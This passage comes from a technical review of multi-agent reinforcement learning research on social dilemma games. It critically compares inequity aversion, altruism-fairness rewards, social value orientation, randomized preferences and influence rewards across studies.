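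### Testing the role of timing

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the penalties work partly because they come early, which eases the credit assignment problem. A guilty agent starts to lose reward as soon as it pulls ahead. An envious agent loses reward while others are overeating and fines them 50 points at that moment. In either case, an agent can learn to hold back without connecting its overeating to the shortage it causes much later.

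To test this, they delivered the intrinsic reward late. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup, and in Harvest, effective policing arose only when the envy penalty coincided with the overeating. If the penalties worked only by changing which outcomes gave the most reward, the delay should have mattered little, because the agents would still have lost about the same amount.

The test is good evidence that timing matters, as the credit assignment account predicts. It does not measure how much of the improvement comes from credit assignment rather than the changed payoffs. Any reward is harder to learn from when it comes late, so a penalty that worked purely by making greed unprofitable might have failed the same test.

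### Why each penalty suits one game

Cleanup requires agents to clean, while Harvest requires them to limit how much they harvest. According to Hughes and colleagues, a Cleanup agent penalized for earning more than others soon learns by trial and error that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce its penalty, since it creates apples for them. Fines may push agents to try new behavior, but they do not make cleaning itself more rewarding.

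In Harvest, a guilty agent gets a much noisier signal. Whether it is ahead at a given moment depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly, so the penalty is a poor guide to whether it was right to leave a particular apple alone. A fine for overeating, by contrast, comes when and where the agent overeats.

Their appendix adds a more formal argument about short-term payoffs. Suppose cooperators earn c and defectors earn a larger amount d, and x of N players cooperate. With a large group, the average payoff is d − (d − c)x/N. If a guilty defector compares itself with this average, its payoff falls to

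d − β(d − c)x/N

The guilt penalty grows with the number of cooperators. If everyone defects, all players earn equal rewards and guilt has no effect. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation only after several agents have begun to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues say that early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

Envy has its greatest effect when few agents cooperate. An envious cooperator loses α(d − c)(1 − x/N), so envy alone makes cooperating worse. But if envious cooperators fine mainly defectors, defectors lose even more, and cooperating can become the better choice. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect such targeting. Agents that police others may avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation, and in Harvest, the behavior that keeps an agent out of a policing agent's way may itself be cooperative. Policing also requires offenders, and Harvest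 has many of them early in learning.

The argument explains the pattern better than it predicts the numbers. Under the formula above, cooperating beats guilty defection only if βx/N exceeds 1, which is impossible with β = 0.05. The trace raises the effective β because it counts each reward repeatedly. If γλ is 0.96, a steady difference in income produces a gap in traces 25 times as large, so a β of 0.05 has the effect of a β of 1.25. Even then, more than four fifths of a large group would have to cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice, yet in Cleanup two steady cleaners out of five were enough. The formula leaves out the apples that a cleaner creates for everyone else, which are central to the informal argument.

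### Guilty agents are easy to exploit

Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable." A group needs a large proportion of guilty agents to solve Cleanup, because guilt restrains only the agents that have it. A selfish agent can stay in the orchard while guilty ones clean, with no penalty for earning more than they do. But a single envious agent can change how a whole group behaves, because its fines lower the payoff of any agent they hit, selfish or not.

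They list two further weaknesses. The penalties depend on what agents have already earned instead of what they can expect to earn, which can mislead the agents in games with a lot of randomness. The designer must also decide how many agents get each penalty, a choice that matters most in games where players are in unequal positions.

### Equality at zero

Inequity aversion does not reward the group's success. If nobody earns anything, everyone is equal and the penalties are zero. Mohamed and colleagues ran into this problem when they retrained the 2018 design with a newer learning algorithm. In Clean Up, agents with a strong guilt penalty stopped eating, and the group harvested nothing in any of the trial runs used to choose the weights. The tuning procedure therefore selected a weak penalty, which limited what the design could achieve.

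They blame the trace for this failure. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Their remedy adds a forecast to each trace:

score of j = trace of j + w × γ × (predicted future return from j's next observation)

with w = (1 − γ) / (1 − γλ), which puts the forecast on the same scale as the trace. The forecast comes from the judging agent's own critic, so it estimates what that agent would earn in j's place. Agents that used these scores, along with estimates of the others' rewards, produced more than agents that used the plain trace with the true rewards. The poorest agent's return more than doubled.

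In a seven-agent version of Commons Harvest, envy greatly reduced returns. The group with the original design ended with an average collective return of −1,935. Even if nobody ate an apple, it would take about 38 successful hits to lose that much. An agent penalized for being behind has a reason to fire at any agent ahead of it, whether or not that agent has taken too much, and the agents could see the gap at every step from the true rewards. They almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The original design performed worse as groups grew, since each agent had more others to fall behind.

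These results are hard to reconcile with the successful policing reported in 2018, but Mohamed and colleagues used a different map, a larger group and another learning algorithm, and they gave the penalties to every agent. At the least, their result shows that policing by envious agents is fragile.

*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the related objection that comparing rewards ignores who created the conditions for earning them. An agent that cleans and one that idles may have the same reward trace. The paper instead estimates an agent's impact by comparing the current surroundings with how they would have looked if that agent had been absent a step earlier. It reports a higher collective reward than inequity aversion in both Cleanup and Harvest, and slightly more cooperation.

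Researchers still set the size of the penalty largely by trial and error. Hughes and colleagues wondered whether evolution could produce inequity aversion without a designer, while Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to derive the size of a guilt penalty from human data. They used an experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for both themselves and a partner, and periodically rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah measured how much more a partner's loss lowered participants' happiness when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had.

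This gave a weight of 1.118. Agents trained with this weight chose the safe option for themselves and a partner 46% of the time, close to the human rate of 48%. Agents with a weight of 1 did so 40% of the time, and agents without guilt did so 10% of the time. But the estimated weight had a standard error of 7.39, which is too large to distinguish it from 1, or even from 0. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant. They also trained each kind of agent only once, so the close match to the human rate may be luck.

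### Adding altruism to fairness

If a concern for equality can leave everyone with nothing, an obvious remedy is to combine it with a concern for others' gains. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both into one formula. For two agents with returns R_self and R_other, the utility is

u = [α R_selfᵖ + (1 − α) R_otherᵖ]^(1/p)

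In this formula, α is the weight on the agent's own return, and p, which can be at most 1, controls the concern for equality. At p = 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum, like the prosocial rewards above. As p falls, the poorer agent's return counts for more. (The paper says that agents ignore inequality at p = 0, but in its formula they do so at p = 1.)

Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and p = 0.2 in Cleanup, which makes an even split of 10 points worth 5 to the agent. Keeping all 10 is worth about 0.02, and giving all 10 away is worth about 1.7. The agents therefore have a strong reason to share. They also have a reason to make the total larger, because an even split of 20 points is worth twice as much as an even split of 10. The utility uses future returns instead of a trace of past rewards, so a cleaner gets credit for apples it has yet to eat.

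The main test was a two-player version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Wei and colleagues trained each design ten times for 50,000 episodes and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode.

| Design | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Group reward per step | Equality of reward | Equality of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
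| Group's average reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

An equality score of 0 in this table means one agent received all the reward or did all the work, and 1 means an even split. Inequity aversion reduced inequality mainly by getting the free rider to leave some apples for the cleaner, and it did little to increase cleaning. When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in 6 runs of the combined design and 3 of inequity aversion.

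In two-player Harvest, the combined design earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.43 for inequity aversion and 0.49 for selfish learners. Its agents collected apples at an almost constant rate throughout the episode, while the other agents slowed down as the apples ran out. Wei and colleagues used the same random seed for every design in this game, so the sizes of the gaps are less certain than in Cleanup.

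They also varied altruism and concern for equality separately. In Cleanup, reducing the weight on an agent's own return increased the total amount of work, but when that weight became extremely small, both reward and work became much less equal. Lowering p, which strengthens the concern for equality, left the total amount of work about the same but divided both work and reward more evenly. In Harvest, more altruism prevented the decline in rewards that selfish learners suffer. A stronger concern for equality had little effect until p reached −10, and even then did not fully prevent the decline. Equality is easy to achieve in Harvest because agents that deplete the map at the same speed end up with equally poor rewards.

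The comparison with inequity aversion is inconclusive because Hughes and colleagues found that guilt worked in groups of five, whereas Wei and colleagues ran their main comparisons with pairs. Their agents also tended not to punish free riders, so it is unclear how well they would do alongside selfish agents.

### When agents are unequal to begin with

All these designs treat a difference in reward as a sign that an agent is behaving badly or being treated unfairly. That is reasonable only if the agents have the same abilities and value the same things. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents differ in either respect.

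They give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and gets an extra five years whatever happens. If both keep quiet, the first-time offender gets 1 year and the repeat offender 6. If the repeat offender betrays a partner who keeps quiet, the betrayer gets 5 years and the partner 3. The betrayer looks like the victim if we compare only the raw sentences, but 5 years is the shortest sentence the betrayer could have received, and 3 years is the longest the partner could have received.

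Demir and colleagues built unequal versions of two games. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colors. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its color. In the unequal version, one agent earned 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5, and the penalties changed in proportion. In the unequal version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and five earned 0.5. Agents had a beam that removed its target from play for 25 steps, as in Perolat and colleagues' game. Demir and colleagues also tested unequal abilities. Some agents in Harvest had a beam with a wider reach, and one agent in Coins could make only coins of its own color appear for 25 steps by taking a coin of the other agent's color.

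Inequity aversion failed badly in Harvest when rewards were unequal. Suppose all ten agents eat at the same rate, so that the low earners have traces of 2 and the high earners 6. With the weights that Demir and colleagues used in Harvest, α = 3 and β = 0.05, each low earner loses (3 / 9) × 20, or about 6.7 points per step, but gains only half a point from an apple. No agent has done anything wrong, and the low earners cannot close the gap by holding back. In the experiment, the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples.

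Another equality-based reward used a different formula to penalize agents for unequal earnings. Low earners responded by aiming the beam at high earners, since removing them narrowed the gap. Both groups used the beam equally often, but high earners spent more time out of play.

Demir and colleagues made three changes to the penalty. The most important is to compare each agent's trace with its own past range:

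adjusted trace = (current trace − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

The adjusted traces all lie between 0 and 1, so low and high earners that eat at the same rate have about equal traces. The designer also multiplies α and β by a separate factor for each type of agent, to hold agents that have more effect on the environment to a higher standard. In Harvest, this factor was 6 for the high earners and 4 for the low earners. Agents also no longer need to know everyone's trace at every step. They learn the traces of agents they can see, and those agents give them the latest available estimates for the rest.

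With the revised penalty, both agents in the unequal version of Coins learned to take only their own coins, and did so faster than with ordinary inequity aversion. In Harvest, low and high earners both harvested and attacked each other less. When some agents had a wider beam, ordinary inequity aversion improved on selfish learning but widened the gap between the two types of agent. The revised penalty removed that gap. These results come from ten training runs per design.

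Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The extra factors also gave the revised design more room for tuning. The researchers chose these factors by hand for each game and type of agent, and in Coins they ranged from 4 to 13.5.

The adjusted trace also has a weakness, because it measures an agent against what it has earned before rather than what it could earn. A cleaner whose trace has never exceeded 2 counts as perfectly well off whenever it reaches 2, even if foragers regularly reach 8. The adjustment therefore cannot distinguish between an agent that gains little from each apple and one that rarely gets to eat.

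## Populations with mixed social preferences

The designs described so far usually give every agent in a group the same social reward. People, however, differ in how much they care about others. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) tested whether such differences also benefit learning agents. They suspected that a shared motive partly caused the lazy agent problem, in which some agents do all the work whoever they play with.

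### Given and effective payoffs

Their design draws on interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978 to explain why people often depart from the predictions of game theory. The theory distinguishes the given matrix, which contains the payoffs in the rules of the game, from the effective matrix, which contains the same outcomes as a player values them after adjusting for how much that player cares about others.

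In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4), an altruist who cares only about the partner's payoff always cooperates, because cooperating is worth 3 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, while defecting is worth 0 and 1. A competitive player who cares only about how far ahead it finishes always defects, because defecting is worth 4 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while cooperating is worth 0 and −4.

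Kelley and Thibaut also noticed that two generous players can hinder each other. Suppose two agents share a river and an orchard. If one cleans the river while the other eats, the eater gets 10 apples and the cleaner gets none. If both clean, each has time to eat only 2 apples, and if neither cleans, each gets 1. An altruist cleans regardless of what its partner does, so two altruists get 4 apples in total, whereas an altruist and a selfish agent get 10, all of which go to the selfish agent.

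### A target for dividing rewards

Psychologists use the term Social Value Orientation (SVO) for the way a person prefers to divide rewards between self and others. McKee and colleagues express it as an angle. If agent i earns rᵢ and the others earn r̄ on average, then

observed angle = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

An agent that earns everything is at 0°, one that earns as much as the others is at 45°, and one that earns nothing while the others earn something is at 90°. Each agent has a target angle, its SVO, and trains on

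Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − observed angle|

where w is a weight. As in the inequity-aversion design, the formula smooths rewards over time before it compares them.

For example, an agent that earns 8 while the others average 2 has an observed angle of arctan(2/8), or about 14°. If its target is 75°, it is 61° short, which lowers its reward by about 0.21 points per step with angles in radians and w = 0.2. To reach 75°, the others' average must be about 3.7 times the agent's own earnings. The agent could achieve this by cutting its earnings to about 0.5 or by helping the others reach an average of about 30.

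The penalty depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so earnings of 80 and 20 give the same angle as 8 and 2. An agent with a 45° target loses reward whether it is ahead of the others or behind them, much as it would with both guilt and envy. An agent with a 0° target loses reward whenever the others earn anything, which makes it slightly more competitive than an ordinary selfish learner. The agent's own extrinsic reward counts in full at every angle, so even a 90° agent gets a point for eating an apple.

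### Thirty agents, five at a time

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents. Each episode used five agents chosen at random, so an agent's partners varied from one episode to the next. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches, so stripping one patch does not affect the others.

In each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of the target angles 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose agents drew their target angles from a bell curve. The curve's mean ranged from 15° to 75°, with 16 populations at each mean, and its standard deviation ranged from 5.6° to 11.3°. The researchers had chosen the weight w for each game by testing uniform groups of altruists, so the choice did not favor the mixed populations.

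| Population | Cleanup return | HarvestPatch return | Cleanup equality | HarvestPatch equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 0° | −10 | 588 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Uniform 45° | 1 | 666 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Uniform 90° | 564 | 1,553 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 0 | 553 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 2 | 659 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 6 | 764 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 319 | 861 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
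| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,939 | 1,168 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

These collective returns appear to cover all 30 agents, since typical individual returns are about a thirtieth as large. In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned about a third more than the mixed populations.

The altruists' high total rewards went to only some of them. Their equality score of 0.29 in HarvestPatch is about what a population would get if 9 of its 30 agents divided everything evenly and the other 21 got nothing. An agent can most easily meet a target of 90° by earning nothing, but some agents must eat apples for the others to be generous. According to McKee and colleagues, most agents came to support the group, while a few specialized in collecting the reward, despite their preference for altruism.

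The researchers therefore turned to the median return, which is low if most agents get little. The mixed populations had higher medians in both games, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. They concluded that diversity produces agents with more general policies.

### Diversity or a higher average?

The results do not establish that diversity caused the improvement. The table has no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the uniform ones in their mean as well as their spread. The mean clearly matters a great deal, since returns among the mixed populations in Cleanup rose from 6 at a mean of 45° to 1,939 at 75°. The comparison of medians does not separate the effects of mean and spread either, because it pools all the populations of each type. Two thirds of the uniform populations were at the extremes, 0° or 90°, and no mixed population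 had its mean at either.

A uniform population at 75° might well have shared its apples more evenly than one at 90°. An agent that never eats has an angle of 90° as long as the others earn something. That exactly meets a 90° target but overshoots a 75° target by 15°, which reduces the agent's reward and gives it a reason to take some apples. This would discourage the extreme specialization seen at 90° even if every agent had the same target.

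The table allows one comparison at the same mean, 45°, where the mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch and the uniform ones earned 666. The gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. In Cleanup, both kinds of population earned almost nothing.

McKee and colleagues also regressed median return on the mean and spread of social preferences in the mixed populations. In HarvestPatch, greater spread was associated with slightly higher median returns when the mean was high (p = 0.030). In Cleanup, where mixed populations did best, the same effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). The regression covered only a narrow range of spreads and excluded uniform populations.

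In their remaining experiments, the researchers compared the behavior of agents with different targets. They took one successful population from each game, both with a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch alone and kept farther away from other agents, which prevented crowding. In Cleanup, an agent cleaned about 17 more units of waste per episode for every 10° added to its target. Agents with higher targets were also more likely to go to the river while they could still see apples to eat, instead of waiting for the orchard to run out.

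These experiments make it plausible that the angle controls behavior in sensible ways. But they compare agents within a mixed population, so they cannot show whether the same agents would have done worse among others with identical targets. The claim about general policies is also based on the median return within each population. The agents met new combinations of partners, but always from the population they had trained with.

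A later experiment did keep the mean fixed. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), McKee, Leibo and colleagues trained populations of four agents on HarvestPatch. Every agent in the uniform populations had a target of 45°, while the mixed populations had targets of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, which also average 45°. The researchers measured how likely two agents were to choose different actions in the same situation. The score was 0.37 for mixed populations and 0.30 for both uniform populations and agents without SVO. Mixed motives therefore made behavior more varied, but the experiment did not compare how much the two kinds of population earned.

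The same paper gives some reason to doubt that varied behavior alone raises returns in this game. Populations of agents without SVO also became more varied as they grew, because the agents started with different random settings and explored separately. Going from one agent to eight raised the variation score from 0 to 0.49, but average returns in HarvestPatch did not differ significantly (192 and 184). In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game for two, the same change raised returns from about 200 to 303. This diversity helped agents work with a partner who shared their goal but did not stop them from eating too many apples.

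Varying how fast agents learn can produce cooperation even when the average learning rate stays the same. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) compared populations in which every agent had a learning rate of 0.2 with populations whose rates ranged evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, which also average 0.2. The uniform populations ended up always defecting. The varied ones settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection, and they earned nearly as much as possible. This is good evidence that differences between agents can themselves affect cooperation, but it is only limited evidence about differences in motives.

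### Training with varied partners

Mixed populations may also be useful as training partners, because an agent that has trained with both generous and selfish partners might cope better with unfamiliar ones. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained agents with different SVOs, froze their policies, and then trained a new, selfish agent to earn as much as it could against them.

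Their formula for SVO differs from the one in the 2020 study:

effective reward of i = rᵢ cos θ + r̄ sin θ

This is a weighted sum, like the rewards for a partner's gains. Wei and colleagues point out that most SVO formulas in the literature are of this kind. An agent at 75° that earns 8 while the others average 2 has an effective reward of 8 × 0.26 + 2 × 0.97, or about 4. It always gains when the others earn more, rather than aiming for a particular split. At 90°, its own earnings have zero weight.

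Three of the games were two-player versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, played on a map. The agents collected green tokens, which stood for cooperation, and red ones, which stood for defection. When one agent hit the other with a beam, the proportions of green and red tokens each held determined their payoffs. In the fourth game, five players ate mushrooms. Red mushrooms rewarded only the eater, green ones rewarded everyone, and blue ones rewarded everyone except the eater. Orange ones gave the eater a small penalty and could destroy red mushrooms.

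In the token games, the agents had SVOs of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, where a negative angle means an agent loses reward when others gain. Four selfish learners trained together learned to collect similar mixes of tokens, but when the agents had different SVOs, those with higher angles collected a larger share of green. In the mushroom game, which added an agent at 90°, agents with low or negative angles ate red mushrooms and even orange ones, while those with high angles ate more green and blue.

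Madhushani and colleagues then tested the new agents with unfamiliar partners from the Melting Pot suite. In each test, the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The scores below are averages over the tests for each game.

| Game | Trained with mixed SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
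| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with mixed partners gave agents a small advantage over training with selfish partners in Stag Hunt and almost none in the mushroom game. In the other two games, agents trained with selfish partners did better. When training also included earlier, less skilled versions of the partners, selfish partners led to better results in all four games. Each score comes from only three training runs, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

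The new agents learned to adapt to their partners in two of the games. In Stag Hunt, agents trained with mixed partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, where the best reply is the opposite of the partner's action, they tended to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. Agents trained with selfish partners did not adapt. However, partners mostly defected in many of the Chicken tests, so knowing how to exploit a cooperator was of limited use.

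In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agents learned to defect against everyone. Their frozen partners, like agents trained on simple shared rewards, either always cooperated or always defected, so the best reply was always to defect. An agent needs partners that react to its behavior to learn reciprocity, and constant defection works badly against the test partners that played tit-for-tat or stopped cooperating after a betrayal.

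### Randomized and uncertain preferences

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, found a way to produce such partners without programming them. In his method, an agent's social preferences change from one episode to the next, and the agents are unsure what they are. Each training episode begins with three steps:

1. The program divides the agents into random groups. An agent may be in a group of its own.
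2. Each agent gets a random weight for its own reward and for that of everyone else in its group, scaled so that its weights add up to 1.
3. Each agent sees a noisy version of all the weights. The amount of noise varies at random between agents and between relationships, and the agent also sees how unreliable each figure is.

If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on agent j, then

training reward of i = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × extrinsic reward of j

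For example, an agent that draws a weight of 0.6 for its own reward and 0.3 for its partner's trains on two thirds of its own reward plus one third of its partner's. The partner draws its weights separately, so it may give the first agent's reward more or less than a one-third share.

Baker reasoned that an agent that cannot tell whether another is a friend or a rival will learn to watch what the other does. Because the policy takes the weights as an input, he could test it after training in the original game by setting each agent's weight on itself to 1 and removing the noise. Training had also included purely selfish episodes. With two agents, the random division separates them about half the time.

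### Reciprocity among selfish agents

The first test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 2, P = 0, S = −2, T = 4) with a 90% chance of another round. Selfish learners ended up always defecting. Agents trained with random, uncertain preferences cooperated with each other, even in tests where each was rewarded only for its own payoff and could see that the same was true of its partner. They also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so their cooperation depended on what their partner did.

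Such cooperation can be in a selfish agent's interest. If a partner cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects forever, steady cooperation earns 2 points per round, or 20 over an average of ten rounds, while an immediate betrayal earns 4. Selfish learners could discover this but rarely do, because they learn to defect before they meet partners that reciprocate. SVO makes agents cooperate by changing their objective, whereas Baker's training uses altered rewards to lead agents to cooperation that is in their interest under the original rewards.

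He also tested which parts of the method mattered. When both agents saw the same noisy weights and had the same level of uncertainty, they never learned to reciprocate and went back to defecting. When they saw different noisy weights but had the same level of uncertainty, they cooperated with each other, but often with a constant defector as well. Making agents play against older versions of their policies 10% of the time also helped.

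Baker also compared the usual random weights with "hard" teams, whose members all gave each other nearly equal weight. By symmetry, the average weight on a partner within a team of two is one half in both cases, so only the variation differs. Agents learned reciprocity sooner with varied weights, and they never learned it with hard teams and no uncertainty. In this experiment, variation in motives helped even though the average was the same, but the motives varied between episodes rather than differing permanently between agents.

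In a harder version, two of three agents played each round while the third watched. After training, agents were more likely to defect against a constant defector they had only watched than against a constant cooperator, so they had learned to track behavior that had not affected them. In another test, an agent played with a cooperative partner, watched that partner play a defector, and then met both. It cooperated more with its old partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but the effect was far from reliable. Selfish learners and agents trained without uncertainty did not learn any reciprocity by watching.

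### Forming teams

Baker then looked at whether agents could decide whom to cooperate with. In the game Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2 points, and the agent it chose gets 1. An agent can therefore gain by switching to a new partner that chooses it back, since it gets 2 points from the new partner and 1 from the old one, which is still choosing it.

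Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with Baker's method formed pairs that often lasted most of the episode, even when the agents were tested with selfish rewards. Pairs were more stable when training involved more uncertainty. They were also more stable when training divided agents into separate groups than when everyone shared some reward with everyone else.

The last game, Oasis, put three agents in a simulated physical world with enough food for two. They gained a point for each step they stayed alive and lost 100 when they died, and they could attack each other. Among selfish learners, deaths were spread fairly evenly. Agents trained with uncertain preferences died less often and earned more on average, but in some cases one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had learned to work together to keep it away from the food.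 Baker counts this as successful team formation. The team did benefit, but it raised the average reward by harming the third agent.

Baker's agents were still imperfect at teamwork. Agents trained from the start in a fixed team of two controlled the food more consistently and earned more reward, while Baker's needed millions of episodes to form teams. He tested only small groups, and expected that working out which agent had caused which reward would become much harder as groups grew.

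In Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with random preferences reached high collective returns, similar to those of earlier methods, though Baker did not compare the results directly because the learning algorithms differed. His baseline in these games was a selfish learner with no social reward, so the improvement could come from sharing reward rather than from varying how much each agent shares. Uncertainty about the preferences made no difference in either game.

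## Agents rewarded for influencing others

The social rewards described so far all depend on the rewards other agents receive. Jaques and colleagues instead proposed giving an agent a bonus whenever its action changes another agent's behavior, whether or not the change benefits either of them. The researchers expected this to help agents cooperate, since agents cannot coordinate without responding to each other.

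### Measuring influence

Suppose agent k acts, and agent j sees the action before choosing its own. The training program calculates k's influence on j in four steps:

1. It looks up how likely j is to take each possible action, given what k just did.
2. It replaces k's action with others that k could have taken, and calculates j's probabilities again for each of them. Everything else stays the same, including what j sees and what its network has stored from earlier steps.
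3. It averages j's probabilities over k's possible actions, giving more weight to those that k was more likely to choose. The average describes how j would behave if it did not know what k had done.
4. It measures how far j's probabilities in step 1 are from this average.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(a) is the probability that j takes action a given what k did, and q(a) is the average from step 3, then

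influence of k on j = Σₐ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Agent k's influence on another agent j is zero if j would have behaved the same way whatever k did. Agent k's influence reward is the sum of its influence on all the other agents, and its total reward includes this sum weighted by β.

Suppose a partner turns left with probability 0.9 if an agent moves and 0.1 if the agent stays. If the agent moves half the time, the partner turns left half the time overall. The influence reward for moving is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Staying earns the same reward, because the partner then turns right with probability 0.9.

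The reward also depends on how predictable the agent is. If it moves 90% of the time, moving earns only 0.025 nats, because the partner's average behavior is close to how it responds to a move. Staying now earns 1.24 nats, but the agent rarely stays, so its average reward falls to about 0.15. An agent that always moves earns nothing, however strongly its partner would react if it stayed. An agent therefore earns a large influence reward only if it varies its actions and other agents respond to the variation.

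The influence reward, averaged over agent k's possible actions, equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one action reveals about the other. When the agent in the example moves half the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. The influence reward is related to empowerment, an older intrinsic reward for single agents that increases with the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of its environment. Jaques and colleagues describe influence as a social form of empowerment, in which another agent's actions take the place of the environment's state. They reward each action's influence rather than the average so that an agent can more easily learn which of its actions had an effect.

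### Movements that became signals

Jaques and colleagues began with groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Only some agents in each group, the influencers, received the influence reward. The influencers acted first at every step, and the others saw those actions before choosing their own. The training program could read the other agents' action probabilities directly from their networks.

The researchers compared these groups with selfish learners and with agents that could see each other's actions but had no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped somewhat, but groups with influencers eventually earned significantly more in both games.

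In one high-scoring Cleanup group, only one agent was an influencer. While the others wandered as they waited for apples to grow, the influencer moved only to go after an apple. When it headed for an apple that a neighbor could not see, the neighbor became more likely to go that way too. When the influencer did not head for the orchard, an agent cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of honeybees and report a similar effect in Harvest.

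The formula helps explain how such a code could arise. If an influencer wanders at random, its movements contain nothing useful, so the others learn to ignore it and it earns no influence reward, but if it moves only when there are apples, the others do better by watching it. But the setting that worked best in Cleanup also gave the influence reward to agents that changed their behavior in response, so they may have had another reason to pay attention. The designers had also provided a channel for the code by giving the other agents the influencer's actions as an input even when it was out of sight.

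In a separate test, one agent was trapped in a box, and the other could either open it or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. A fully trained selfish learner never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of trajectories, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward rose sharply when it did.

The test confirms that the reward works as designed, but it does not show that influence is generally helpful. With unlimited apples, the agent lost almost nothing by freeing a competitor, and the game gave it no harmful action that was equally influential. If the agent could have shut a free partner in the box, that might have changed the partner's behavior just as much.

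### Messages that others can ignore

Jaques and colleagues next gave every agent a way to send messages. At each step, each agent chose one symbol from a small set with no preset meanings, and the others received it one step later. The agent's network had separate outputs for movements and messages. Movements earned only the game's reward, while messages could also earn the influence reward. The training program calculated the influence reward as before, but with alternative messages instead of alternative actions.

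Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because sending a message carries no penalty and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Self-interested learners usually fail to use it well. Agents trained with the influence reward learned faster and earned more reward for most of training than agents that learned their messages from extrinsic reward alone. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the messages on the influence reward alone.

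Agents with the influence reward also matched their symbols to their actions more consistently, but consistency alone does not prove that agents are communicating. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) found that agents may send informative messages that no other agent acts on. The influence reward discourages such messages because an agent earns nothing for a message if no other agent responds to it.

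Jaques and colleagues therefore also measured the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another's next action. It was high for agents with the influence reward, but only at the steps, less than 10% of the total, where influence was at least average. This suggests that listeners responded to only a few messages. Agents without the influence reward showed almost no sign of coordinating through messages.

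The agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more extrinsic reward. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages contained useful information.

That is plausible, but other factors matter too. Correlations of this size account for about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest. Good training settings may also explain part of these correlations, by making agents better at both using messages and collecting apples.

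### Predicting what others will do

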